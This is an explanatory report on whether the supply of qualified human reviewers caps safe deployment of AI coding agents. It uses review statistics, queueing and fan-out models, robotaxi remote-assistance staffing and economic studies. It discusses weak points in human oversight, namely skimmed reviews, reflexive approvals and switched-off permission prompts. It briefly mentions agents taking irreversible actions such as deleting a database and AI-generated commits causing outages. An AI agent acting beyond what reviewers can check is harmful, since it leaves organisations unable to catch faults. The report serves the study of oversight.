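# Qualified human reviewers as a limit on the deployment of AI agents

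## The claim that human reviewers limit safe deployment

An AI agent uses tools to carry out a task over many steps without a person's instructions at each one. Most current agents run on a large language model, the kind of model behind chatbots. The model picks an action, a program carries it out and returns the result to the model, and the cycle repeats until the agent reaches its goal or hits a stopping condition. Software developers use agents more than any other profession does. According to the *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security guidance, coding agents in 2026 execute commands, install packages, edit files, run tests, access the network and push work to a shared code store. Many developers leave automatic acceptance switched on, so the agent acts with the developer's full permissions and little supervision.

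In many organisations, a person still reviews an AI agent's work before it takes effect. In software, this review takes place on a pull request, a proposed code change that an author submits before anyone merges it into the shared version. One or more reviewers read the changed lines, leave comments, wait for revisions, and approve or reject the result. The claim is that the supply of qualified reviewers limits how far organisations can use agents safely.

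### What code review is for

Code review began as a way to find defects. In 1976 Michael Fagan of IBM formalised the code inspection, in which a group went through a program line by line in long meetings. Most companies have since moved to a lighter process, in which a colleague reads the change on screen when time allows. Bacchelli and Bird, in *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review*, asked 873 programmers and testers at Microsoft why they review code. Finding defects was the top reason for 44%, and improving the code, such as its readability and consistency, was the top reason for 39%. Fewer than one in ten put spreading knowledge first, though nearly everyone interviewed for the study mentioned it unprompted.

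Reviewers' comments did not match their stated goals. Bacchelli and Bird classified 570 review comments and found that 14% concerned defects, mostly minor logic errors. Five comments concerned security.

Google introduced code review mainly to force developers to write code that other developers could understand, according to one of its first employees, cited in *Modern Code Review* (Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues, 2018). Review also meant that more than one person knew each piece of code, so the knowledge stayed when somebody left.

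Review also keeps someone accountable for the work. Software engineers interviewed for *Understanding the Building Blocks of Accountability in Software Engineering* (2024) said it holds team members to the quality others expect. This effect may depend on who the reviewer is. In *Engagement in Code Review* (2025), engineers treated quality as a shared responsibility when colleagues reviewed their code, but as a matter of personal standards when a language model did.

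### Why reading used to keep pace with writing

For a long time few teams had to plan for review capacity, because writing code took longer than reviewing it. Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Code Review*, calls this a "happy accident of relative speed", since an experienced engineer could read a change faster than a newer colleague could write it. Sadowski and colleagues studied Google's logs of 9 million changes from 2014 to 2016 and found that the median developer wrote about three changes a week and reviewed four. The median change touched 24 lines, and reviewing took a median of 2.6 hours a week. Half of all changes completed the whole review process in under four hours.

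*Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes a team at OpenAI that let agents write everything. Three engineers merged roughly 1,500 pull requests in five months, an average of 3.5 per engineer per day, which is more in a day than Google's median developer wrote in a week. The code grew to about a million lines, or roughly 650 per pull request. Comparing that average with Google's median of 24 lines is imprecise, but the gap is more than twentyfold, and people read no faster than they did in 2016.

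### When review becomes the binding constraint

An input is a binding constraint when adding more of it would raise output, while adding more of the other inputs would do little. Suppose, for illustration, that agents write 100 changes a day and five reviewers each spend two hours a day on review. At fifteen minutes per change, each reviewer checks eight, so the team checks 40. Doubling the number of agents would leave the total at 40, but hiring a sixth reviewer would raise it to 48, so review is the binding constraint. If the agents wrote only 30 changes a day, a sixth reviewer would have nothing to check, and writing would be the constraint. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) applies the same idea to the whole economy, with human capacity to verify as the constraint on growth.

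Review capacity is the amount of output a team can check to a stated standard. The team can review only 40 of the 100 changes if each takes fifteen minutes, but it can review all 100 if its manager accepts six minutes for each.

A limit on deployment therefore differs from a limit on safe deployment. A firm that is short of reviewers can still ship code that nobody has read. On the OpenAI project, Lopopolo writes, "our bottleneck became human QA capacity" (QA is quality assurance, the checking of a product before release). The project kept shipping because human review of pull requests is optional there and agents do almost all the reviewing. The product was an internal trial version with some hundreds of users, and Lopopolo judges that in such a setting corrections are easy and waiting is a serious drawback. Similarly, *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) reports that 61%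 of agent-written pull requests in popular open-source projects have no recorded review, though maintainers may have read some of them without leaving a record.

Deployment counts as safe when the expected harm from undetected faults stays below a level that someone has chosen. A rough formula shows what that asks of reviewers. Let N be the number of changes, p the share that carry a serious fault, d the detection rate (the share of those faults that review finds) and H the average damage from a fault that gets through. Then

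expected harm = N × p × (1 − d) × H.

If 2% of 100 daily changes contain serious faults, reviewers who catch 75% of those faults miss one every two days on average. If the volume triples, there are six serious faults a day, and reviewers must catch about 92% of them to keep missing only one every two days. An organisation that tolerates a fixed total amount of harm therefore needs reviewers to check each change better as volume grows, even though they have less time for each one. An organisation that accepts a fixed amount of harm per change, because each change also brings some benefit, only needs the detection rate to hold steady.

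The formula also implies two ways to ease the limit without adding reviewers. Agents that make fewer serious faults lower p, and choosing work in which failure does little harm lowers H. Osmani makes the second point in saying that the review a change needs depends on its "blast radius". A prototype with no users can need much less human review than a payments system, even if both use the same agents.

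### Queues and thinner checks

Each day, the invented team receives 100 changes, 60 more than its reviewers can read properly. If nothing merges without a full reading, the excess changes wait. After two working weeks the queue holds 600 changes, which is fifteen days' work for the whole team, and it is still growing. If the team is under pressure to keep the queue short, reviewers spread the same ten hours of reading across all 100 changes, at six minutes each. They then skim a change, give it a silent approval (one without any written comment) or, at the extreme, don't read it at all.

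Review queues are easy to detect because every code platform records how long a change waited. It is much harder to tell when reviewers have become less careful, since waiting times fall, output rises, and a careless approval leaves almost the same record as a careful one. A firm that tracked only delays could conclude that it had plenty of reviewers even though their checks had become much less reliable.

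Both symptoms occur together in practice. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, surveyed 2,590 developers at a large multinational software company in July and August 2026. Among those who had worked there or elsewhere before AI-assisted writing, 56% said keeping up with the volume of reviews had become harder, and 22% said it had become easier. 47% said their reviews now fell short of what they had wanted to do more often than before, and 19% said this happened less often. One interviewee said of code authors, "they want an approval, they don't want a review." These answers rely on memory, and people may blame AI for a workload that would have grown anyway. However, company records also suggest both problems. At a firm that He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed for 28 months in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans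 Can Review*, changes took longer from start to finish while human reviews became rarer and thinner. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) also calls review a bottleneck and says many pull requests are only skimmed, though it announces a product for this problem, so Anthropic has an interest in the claim.

### The argument, premise by premise

The case that reviewers limit safe deployment runs as follows.

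1. A person can check only so much in an hour.
2. Beyond that pace, checks get worse.
3. Organisations cannot add qualified reviewers quickly.
4. Safety needs checks that only qualified people can make.

Therefore the supply of qualified reviewers caps safe deployment.

The claim is about qualified reviewers, meaning people with the skill, knowledge of the system, time and authority to find a serious fault and stop it. Someone who lacks any one of these can still approve an agent's work.

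Premise 1 rests on the fact that reviewing is mostly understanding. A tester told Bacchelli and Bird that understanding the code takes up most of the reviewing time, and the hardest thing to work out is often why the author made the change. Agents add to this work because they produce plans, tool calls and intermediate results faster than people can meaningfully review them, as Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026). It would count against the premise if a tool let reviewers get through several times as many changes an hour while finding the same share of faults. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 68% said AI had made their reviewing faster, but nobody measured how many faults they caught, so the result doesn't meet this test.

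The natural way to test premise 2 is to plant known faults in a set of changes, vary how fast people must read, and see whether the detection rate falls. If the rate stayed flat, that would refute the premise, at least over the range of speeds tested. Records from working teams could also weaken it, if reviews grew thinner year after year and serious incidents did not rise. A study by He and colleagues provides some evidence of this kind. It found no rise in the share of changes that developers later had to undo, even as human review thinned. But that measure misses faults that nobody has noticed yet, and automated review was expanding at the same time, so the finding weakens the premise but does not disprove it.

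Adding reviewers is difficult because they need to know the particular system. Of the programmers Bacchelli and Bird surveyed, 91% said unfamiliar files take longer to review, and 82% said reviewers who know the files give different feedback, chiefly deeper and more detailed. A skilled engineer who has just been hired is therefore not yet a qualified reviewer. Premise 3 would fail if newcomers matched veterans' detection rates within weeks, or if organisations had a reserve of qualified people to draw on. Such a reserve is a serious possibility, because agents are taking over the writing of code and the people who used to write it know the system. The median respondent to Newman and colleagues' survey spent six to ten hours a week on review, which leaves most of a working week. It is less clear whether respondents could spend the remaining hours on review, since 56% said it drains them more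 than it used to, and many have other duties that agents have not taken over.

Premise 4 is the easiest to challenge. Evidence that software catches serious faults as well as qualified people do would count against it, as would evidence that human review never caught many of them. There is already a fair amount of evidence for the second. Defects made up that 14% of comments at Microsoft, and when Sadowski and colleagues asked 44 Google engineers about a recent review, two said its comments had found a bug. Neither figure is decisive, because a count of comments gives a misnamed variable the same weight as a security hole in the login system, and it misses any extra care that authors may take when they expect a colleague to read their code. Still, anyone who holds that human review keeps software safe has to explain why it turns up so few serious faults.

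If all four premises hold, they establish that a cap exists, but not that anyone has reached it. A team whose agents write 30 changes a day and whose reviewers can properly read 40 is under the cap, so more reviewers would not help it.

### Two opposing views

Some institutions rely on human review as the safeguard. The EU's AI Act requires effective human oversight of high-risk systems, and OWASP has guidelines that call for human review of every pull request. In August 2026, members of Debian, the volunteer project behind a free operating system, rejected a ban on AI-assisted contributions. They adopted a resolution, quoted in Slashdot's *Debian Decides*, under which uploading AI-generated material "without appropriate human review" goes against the project's established practice. The losing proposal, on the page for Debian's *General Resolution*, had objected that "a shrinking number of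 human volunteers" must manually review the code. Help Net Security's *Debian developers rejected an LLM ban and left disclosure voluntary* noted that Debian's answer to AI risk depends on human review, which a high volume of code puts under strain. Mitchell and colleagues also want human oversight, but they warn that a person's presence does not make it reliable.

The other camp regards human review as a burden that is no longer useful. StrongDM, a software company, tells its agents that "Code must not be reviewed by humans" (quoted by Newman and colleagues). *The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026) makes the academic case that agents can serve every purpose of review more cheaply, and that requiring humans to read code only turns the review queue into the "binding constraint".

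The two camps agree that humans read slowly. They disagree about premise 4, but less than the slogans suggest, because Monperrus would keep human approval for high-risk changes, novel architecture and code for which the law requires a named person to be accountable. The cap would still apply to those changes, and how much it limited an organisation would depend on how many of its changes fell into that group.

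## How many agents one person can oversee

How many agents one person can oversee depends on when that person has to pay attention. A developer can approve each action before the agent takes it, watch the agent and interrupt when something looks wrong, or review only the finished result.

Approving each action takes a lot of attention per agent. The agent waits for approval before it edits a file or runs a command, so the person has to stay nearby and respond whenever it stops. Watching an agent work requires fewer decisions but constant attention, and someone who splits their time between two agents misses about half of what each one does. Reviewing the finished result leaves the person free while the agent works, but the reviewer must then reconstruct what the agent did and why. The review also comes too late to stop an action that has already taken effect, such as deleting a database.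 This method suits work like a pull request, which changes nothing until someone merges it.

Users of coding agents tend to stop approving each action as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions on Claude Code, the company's coding agent, let it run with no manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted more often, on about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approval to active monitoring. The figures are consistent with that, but the more experienced users didn't interrupt the other 91% of turns, and usage logs don't record whether anyone was watching. Not every interruption catches a fault,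 either. About a third supplied missing technical context or a correction, while 17% came because Claude was slow, hanging or doing too much.

People who still approve each action rarely refuse. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts, though they reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. Anthropic suspects that many users click by reflex, but most prompts probably concern harmless commands, which could also explain the high approval rate. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts switched off. In August 2026 the company replaced the prompts with an automated check by default on its individual and team plans. As people stop approving single actions, they do more of their checking on the finished work.

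### The capacity inequality

For finished work, the reading that agents create has to fit into the time that reviewers have:

agents × outputs per agent × share reviewed × minutes per review ≤ reviewers × minutes available.

Suppose 20 reviewers each have two hours a day for reviews, and each change takes 30 minutes to review. The team can review 80 changes a day, which is every change from ten agents that each make eight a day. The same team could oversee 50 such agents if it reviewed only one change in five.

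Both arrangements satisfy the inequality, but the one with fifty agents is much less safe. If, as assumed earlier, 2% of changes carry a serious fault and reviewers catch 75% of the faults in what they read, ten agents produce 1.6 serious faults a day, of which 0.4 get through. Fifty agents produce eight. Reviewers who read a random fifth of the changes catch 1.2 of these faults, so 6.8 get through, seventeen times as many. Choosing the riskiest changes for human review would help, but even if all eight faults were in the fifth that people read, two a day would still get through.

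The figure of 30 minutes per review is a reasonable assumption, but it is the least certain number here. The Google medians from Sadowski and colleagues work out to roughly 40 minutes per change. That estimate is crude, and the larger changes that agents submit may take longer to review.

Repeat readings also use up capacity. If a third of changes need a second reading of the same length, 80 review slots cover only 60 changes. Reviewers may also have little time to spare for agents. In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Jarmak (2026) assumes that review capacity in large organisations was scarce before agents began submitting changes. A team that already spends half its review time on code written by people has 40 slots left, enough for five agents that each submit eight changes a day.

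### Why queues grow before capacity runs out

The inequality compares daily averages, but changes arrive unevenly, so a team can satisfy it and still have a long queue. A reviewer who has nothing to read for half an hour in the morning can't save that time for the afternoon, when five changes arrive together. As the average arrival rate approaches the team's capacity, reviewers have less spare time to clear each cluster before the next one arrives.

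Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, has a simple formula for one reviewer. If λ changes arrive on an average day and the reviewer can complete μ a day, then

average time in the system = 1/(μ − λ).

This time includes both the wait and the review. For a reviewer who can complete ten changes a day, it works out as follows.

| Arrivals per day | Average time in the system | Average number of changes waiting or under review |
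|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.2 days | 1 |
| 8 | 0.5 days | 4 |
| 9 | 1 day | 9 |
| 9.5 | 2 days | 19 |
| 9.9 | 10 days | 99 |

Raising arrivals from 8 to 9.5 a day makes the average change take four times as long, even though the reviewer still has spare capacity.

The formula assumes that changes arrive independently at a steady average rate, and that review times follow an exponential distribution, with many short reviews and a few long ones. It also assumes that one reviewer takes the changes in order, that nobody withdraws a change, and that the reviewer never speeds up. The averages apply only once the queue has settled, which takes a long time when the reviewer is near capacity.

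Real teams break most of these assumptions, which can make delays longer or shorter than the formula predicts. If every review took the same time, the queue would be shorter, but the average delay would still rise steeply, from 0.3 days to just over one. The queue would be longer if agents worked overnight and submitted everything at nine in the morning. A reviewer who reads faster as the queue grows keeps delays below the predicted level but checks the work less thoroughly, as described earlier.

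Changes wait much less time when reviewers share a queue. If the 20 reviewers above are interchangeable and share a single queue at 95% of capacity, with the same random arrivals and review times, a change waits about a fifth of a day before someone picks it up. If each reviewer has a separate queue at the same load, it waits nearly five days. But sharing only works if every reviewer can review every change. When only two people understand the payments code, changes to it have to wait for one of them, even if other reviewers are free.

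### Fan-out

Research on robots supplies another way to calculate the limit, which starts with how long a machine can work alone. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, call the number of robots that one person can operate effectively the fan-out. Neglect time is how long a robot keeps performing acceptably while the person ignores it. Interaction time is how long the person then has to spend on it. Each robot goes through a cycle of neglect and interaction, so it takes up this share of the person's time:

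interaction time / (interaction time + neglect time).

The person runs out of time when the shares of all the robots add up to one. Fan-out is therefore one divided by that share:

fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1.

An AI agent that works alone for 25 minutes and then needs five minutes of attention takes up a sixth of a person's time, so one person can oversee six such agents. While one agent works alone for 25 minutes, the person spends five minutes on each of the other five.

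In practice six is too many, partly because switching between agents takes time. Olsen and Goodrich divide an interaction into choosing which robot to help, understanding its situation, planning what it should do, and giving the instruction. Choosing takes longer as the number of robots grows, and the person has to regain context after every switch. Olsen and Goodrich think regaining context probably contributes most to the upper limit on fan-out, however capable the robots are. If it adds two minutes to each interaction in the example, fan-out falls from 6 to 4.6, and if it adds five, to 3.5. Software can choose which agent to help next, but a person who doesn't know why the software chose it may need longer to understand the situation.

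Calls for help also coincide. Six agents that need five minutes each fill the half-hour exactly only if they take turns. If working times and interaction times both vary at random around the same averages, each agent waits about seven minutes per cycle for attention and the person is idle for about a fifth of the time, according to a standard queueing calculation. Together the six agents then complete 9.7 cycles an hour instead of 12.

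Agents that run longer don't necessarily raise fan-out, because interaction time can increase along with neglect time. An agent that works for 50 minutes instead of 25 may produce twice as much to check. If checking then takes ten minutes instead of five, fan-out stays at six. Olsen and Goodrich note that slowing a robot down also lengthens its neglect time, but this doesn't help with a task in which speed matters.

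Neglect time also depends on the person. Someone who distrusts a robot intervenes before it needs help. In *Fan-Out Revisited*, Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025) therefore separate how long a robot can operate on its own from how long the person thinks it can. They found that the two most common fan-out models overestimated the number of robots people could handle. With coding agents, too much trust may be the greater danger. A developer who leaves agents alone for longer than they can work reliably will seem to have a high fan-out until someone finds the errors.

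Claude Code's usage data gives some idea of real neglect times. Anthropic found that the median turn lasted about 45 seconds in early 2026. A person who needed another 45 seconds to respond could keep only two such agents busy. About one turn in a thousand lasted more than 25 minutes in autumn 2025, and by January the longest one in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes. By August 2026 Anthropic was describing models that users could leave running for hours. A single fan-out figure for coding agents would therefore mean little. A team can measure its own fan-out by adding agents until performance stops improving, a method Olsen and Goodrich suggest for robots. For code, the sensible measure of performance is the number of changes that pass a full review, since the number submitted will keep rising as the team adds agents.

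### Remote staff for robotaxis

Robotaxi companies employ people who help driverless cars remotely, and their staffing offers a test of fan-out on public roads. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that, as of 17 February 2026, about 70 remote assistance staff were on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about 43 vehicles per person. Axios' *Robotaxi rankings show Waymo lead, China's rise* (2026) put the fleet at 3,500 in June, but the ratio can't be updated without a staff count for that month.

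The figure of 43 includes cars that are charging or out of service, so distance driven is a better guide. Waymo's cars were driving over four million miles a week. Keeping seventy people on duty around the clock takes 11,760 staff hours a week, so each staff hour covered about 340 miles. Assuming the cars averaged 15 miles an hour, that was roughly 23 hours of driving per staff hour.

Remote workers at other companies oversee fewer vehicles each, but their jobs are different. Chinese regulators long required about one remote operator for every three vehicles, according to Human Progress' *As of February 17, 2026, Waymo has approximately 70 remote assistance agents*. Pony.ai, a Chinese operator, had one for every 20 in early 2025 and aimed for one per 30 by the end of that year. According to an account from the Center for Internet and Society at Stanford Law School, remote staff at Baidu,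 another Chinese operator, steer and brake the car themselves, whereas Waymo's staff only give advice. Driving a car takes a person's full attention, which limits how many vehicles each of them can oversee.

Companies described how their remote assistance works in letters to US Senator Edward Markey in early 2026. Waymo wrote that its staff don't monitor the cars but wait in a common pool for requests. It said that an exchange typically lasts seconds and that the car resolves most requests itself before anyone answers. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, wrote that a truck should reach safety on its own if nobody responds, for example by pulling off the freeway. All seven companies that Markey questioned refused to disclose how often staff intervene, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by his office. Without that number, outsiders can't calculate neglect time for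 any of these fleets.

High ratios like Waymo's depend on the cars needing help at different times. In December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask staff to confirm. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals in a day and that a spike in requests created a backlog. Some answers came so late that waiting cars added to the congestion. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that it looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. Stanford CIS pointed out that some robotaxis were also blocking others, so clearing the streets could mean freeing cars in a particular order.

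A shared problem can quickly overwhelm a person who oversees many agents. If 43 cars call one person at once and each answer takes 30 seconds, the last car waits 21 minutes. Caixin Global (2026) reports a larger failure, in which nearly 100 Baidu robotaxis stalled in Wuhan on 31 March 2026. Coding agents could produce the same kind of surge if a broken test system stopped them all at the same time. As a remedy, Waymo gave its cars information about power cuts so that they could proceed more decisively, which in fan-out terms lengthens neglect time.

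### Answering requests and finding faults

Waymo's ratio is a poor guide to code review, because its remote assistants respond to requests from the cars. A code reviewer has to find out whether anything is wrong with a change that the agent has presented as finished. The time needed to answer requests grows with the number of requests, whereas the time needed to look for unreported faults grows with the total amount of work, including the work that turns out to be fine. If Waymo's staff had to look for mistakes that the cars hadn't detected, they would have to watch the driving itself. At 23 hours of driving per staff hour, watching all of it in real time would take more than twenty times as many people.

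A staffing ratio also does not show whether remote assistants give correct answers. Markey's office cites a U.S. National Transportation Safety Board investigation, which found that a Waymo car illegally passed a stopped school bus after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant.

Anthropic found that Claude Code stops to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, but cautions that the agent may not be stopping at the right moments. One person might well be able to answer questions from dozens of agents, but someone would still have to check the finished work for faults the agents didn't ask about.

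### Setting a load limit

Organisations can plan for these limits by capping the work they send to each person. Zoox, according to its letter to Markey, tracks how busy its remote robotaxi staff are in real time, and when necessary it brings in more staff, transfers work to another centre or makes fewer robotaxis available. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, recommends something similar for AI agents. An organisation would set a maximum sustainable load per reviewer for each level of risk. Above that load, it would slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers.

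Reid and colleagues don't propose a number, and the right one depends on how much delay a team can accept. The 20 reviewers in the example could check at most 80 changes a day. Planning for 80% of that would mean 64 changes, or eight agents instead of ten, and would leave eight hours of reviewer time unassigned every day. The team needs those hours when changes arrive in clusters, though a manager may be tempted to fill them by adding agents.

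A cap on the number of changes can't prevent skimming, so Reid and colleagues would also track how long reviewers spend on each change and how many planted errors they catch. If the team catches clearly fewer planted errors at 64 changes a day than at 40, 64 is too many, even if the queue is short.

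## Whether review is now the slowest stage in software

Reviewers can have too much work without limiting how much a company produces. If a team submits ten changes a day and the wait for approval grows from two days to three and stays there, ten changes still leave the queue every day, each a day later. Output suffers only if the queue keeps growing, if authors abandon changes that wait too long, or if people hold work back because they expect a delay. To show that review limits output, a study needs evidence that extra code isn't becoming extra finished software, and that the loss happens at review rather than at another stage.

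Two large economic studies from 2026 come closest to providing this. One follows individual developers on public projects, and the other follows firms.

### From written code to released software

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, measured how much developers' output rose after they adopted AI tools. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the dominant code-hosting platform, by combining public activity records with Microsoft's internal data on tool use. They compared three generations of tools. Autocomplete suggests code as the developer types. Interactive agents edit files and run tests while the developer watches. Autonomous agents work on a task alone and return a pull request.

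Developers often adopt a new tool when they are about to be busy, so comparing their activity before and after adoption would overstate the tool's effect. Demirer and colleagues therefore paired each adopter with a developer who never adopted the tool, had been similarly active over the previous 12 weeks, and had also just opened a pull request. They took the second developer's activity from exactly a year earlier, when fewer people were using AI tools without leaving a public trace. They then compared how the two developers' activity changed over the following months. As a check, they repeated the comparison for two products unrelated to AI and found very small effects.

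The combined effects for a developer who had adopted all three generations were as follows. A commit is a saved set of related edits, and a release is a version of the software packaged for users.

| Weekly activity | Multiple of the level without AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests opened | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

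Commits rose 180%, projects 50% and releases 30%. Individual generations of tools had smaller effects, but their increases also shrank between writing code and releasing it. Interactive agents raised lines of code by 741%, pull requests by 65% and releases by 20%. Autocomplete raised lines of code by 228%, commits by 36% and releases by 10%.

Total output rose by less than these percentages, which Demirer and colleagues calculated by averaging each developer's percentage change. They give an example in which one developer goes from 1 commit a week to 2, and another from 100 to 110. The average gain is 55%, but together the two produce only 11% more. The effects measured in the study were also larger for less active developers.

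The figure for releases comes from a smaller group because the analysis leaves out developers who had released nothing in the weeks before adoption, since a percentage change from zero is undefined. Among adopters of GitHub's autonomous agent, this left about 7,300 of the 57,000 people whose commits the study counted. Some of the fall from 180% to 30% may therefore come from comparing different groups of people.

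Demirer and colleagues attribute the fall to human bottlenecks at later stages, including the review of pull requests. Their data don't separate review from the other later stages, but they suggest that much of the loss happens after review. The data cover only activity on each project's main branch, the shared version of the code, and in a project that reviews pull requests, a commit normally reaches that branch after review. The 180% rise is therefore largely a rise in code that had already passed whatever checks the project required.

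Release schedules could account for part of the loss. A project that publishes a version every month will still publish twelve a year even if each one contains three times as many changes. The count of projects has a similar weakness, because a developer who adds five features to one project has still worked on one project. The study does establish that a large increase in code has led to a much smaller increase in releases.

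### The weak-link argument

Economists explain gains that shrink in this way with the weak-link hypothesis. When a product must pass through several stages, the stages that improve least limit the total gain. Demirer and colleagues built a model on this idea, in which people at each stage combine the previous stage's output with their own effort, including review, coordination and design decisions.

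How much the total rises depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. At zero, inputs work only in fixed proportions, like bicycle frames and wheels. Above one, a large supply of one input can make up for a shortage of the other. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of 0.25 between the output of earlier stages and human effort, so extra code does little to replace the people who work on it later.

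The model uses a standard formula known as a CES (constant elasticity of substitution) function. For a single stage,

total = [w × A^ρ + (1 − w) × H^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

A is the AI output that arrives at the stage, H is the human effort there, w is the weight on AI output, and σ is the elasticity. An elasticity of 0.25 makes ρ equal to −3. If the two inputs have equal weights, which is an assumption for illustration and not an estimate, the formula becomes

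total = (½ × A⁻³ + ½ × H⁻³)^(−1/3).

With both inputs at 1, the total is 1. If AI output doubles, the expression in brackets is ½ × ⅛ + ½ = 0.5625, and raising that to the power −1/3 gives a total of 1.21, an increase of 21%.

| AI output | Human effort | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.21 |
| 10 | 1 | 1.26 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 1.26 |
| 2 | 2 | 2.00 |
| 10 | 2 | 2.51 |

Unlimited AI output raises the total by only 26%. At the start, doubling AI output or doubling human effort would raise the total equally. Once AI output has risen tenfold, human effort is the binding constraint, so doubling it nearly doubles the total, while more AI output adds almost nothing. If the elasticity were one and the weights unchanged, doubling AI output would raise the total by 41%, and the total would have no ceiling.

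The gain shrinks again at every further stage. If the 21% gain passes through a second stage with the same weights and unchanged human effort, 9% is left. Even unlimited output at the beginning yields a gain of only 10% after two stages. A tool that helps at a late stage can therefore raise final output more than a much more powerful tool that only writes code.

The elasticity estimate of 0.25 is weaker evidence for a human bottleneck than it may seem. As DX's *Five studies that are changing how I think about AI* explains, Demirer and colleagues inferred it from how quickly the gains shrink between stages, so it can't independently confirm what causes the shrinkage. If fixed release schedules produced part of the fall, they would also have lowered the estimate. Human effort in the model also covers much more than review, so the estimate doesn't measure how badly projects need reviewers in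 particular.

The worked example also holds human effort constant, but a firm can move people from writing code to reviewing it. In the model, AI output is worthless until somebody reviews it, so its limit doesn't apply to a firm that merges changes without reviewing them.

### Review times inside firms

Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, measured review itself. Their data come from Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking engineering teams. The software links code changes to calendars and to Jira, where teams list their tasks. Chen and Stratton compared firms that adopted AI tools early with firms that adopted them late or not at all. The comparison is valid if the firms would otherwise have developed similarly, which they argue is plausible because adoption dates depend heavily on how long security checks, legal approval and small trials take.

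The paper measures finished work by the number of resolved Jira issues. An issue is a task, such as fixing a fault or adding a feature, and it counts as resolved once the code is in use. The August 2026 version covers 718 firms up to March. After firms adopted agents, pull requests rose 23%, but resolved issues did not rise significantly, and the estimates rule out an increase of more than 12%.

A November revision extended the data to August 2026 and covers 655 firms and 720,542 engineers. Woodruff (2026), in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, gives its main estimates for firms that adopted agents.

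| Measure | Change after adoption |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | +44% |
| Pull requests | +35.7% |
| Resolved issues | +13.7% (borderline significance) |
| Time from submission to approval | +56.1% |
| Wait before a reviewer starts | +59.9% |
| Time in active review | +58.5% |
| Comments per change | +38.6% |
| Labour spent on coding | −22.7% |
| Labour spent on review | +43.4% |
| Bug reports per developer | No significant change |

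The August paper also found that reviews took longer and had more comments, and that a larger share of changes needed revision.

The waiting times are the best evidence that review in particular has slowed, because they measure only the time from submission to approval. The gap between code and finished work is harder to interpret. If pull requests rose 35.7% and resolved issues 13.7%, each resolved issue now takes about 19% more pull requests. Larger tasks don't seem to be the reason. In the August version, Chen and Stratton used machine learning to predict how long an engineer would need for each issue, and the average didn't change. Other possible reasons include changes stuck in the queue and work that takes several attempts to get right. In both cases, review would be absorbing part of the extra code.

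The labour figures suggest that firms kept up with more code by assigning more of people's time to review, while people read at about the same pace. Firms put 43% more labour into reviewing 44% more lines, so labour per line hardly changed, though dividing one average by another is only approximate because firms differ. This supports a more modest conclusion than Woodruff's, which is that the typical firm responds to more code "by reading harder". The 58.5% increase in active review time per pull request probably includes periods when nobody was reading, for example while an author made corrections. If it were all reading time, 35.7% more pull requests would have required about 115% more review labour.

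That shift of labour is also relevant to whether firms have a reserve of reviewers. At the average rates of change, an engineer who used to spend 20 hours a week coding and six reviewing would code for about four and a half fewer hours and review for a little over two and a half more. This engineer would still have time to spare, yet changes wait longer. One likely reason is that reviewers need to know the code. Woodruff reports that people already familiar with the code carried out 82.8% of reviews.

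Users aren't reporting more bugs, so if more code of lower quality is arriving, reviewers may be catching the additional bugs. But bug reports miss faults that nobody has noticed yet, and Woodruff notes that the paper has no data on incidents. In one of the paper's 21 interviews, an engineer described outages caused by AI-generated commits, after which the company required senior approval for such code. By contrast, human reviews became thinner at the company that He and colleagues followed, which had set its engineers a target of doubling output.

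Chen and Stratton also simulate the next five years. If review continues at its current pace, software output rises 57.8% by 2031, or about 10% a year, and then levels off. If review speeds up as fast as coding does, output rises 341.4%, or about 35% a year. Output levels off in the first scenario for the same reason it reaches a ceiling in the CES example. The model already treats review as a bottleneck, so these scenarios estimate how much output the bottleneck would prevent but don't test whether it exists.

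They also pressure managers to speed up review. Woodruff fears that some will do it by letting software approve more changes automatically, instead of giving reviewers smaller changes and better tools.

### Figures from companies that sell developer tools

Much of the public discussion relies on data from companies that sell software to engineering teams. These companies can observe thousands of teams, but their comparisons usually lack a control group, and several of them sell products marketed as a way to relieve a bottleneck.

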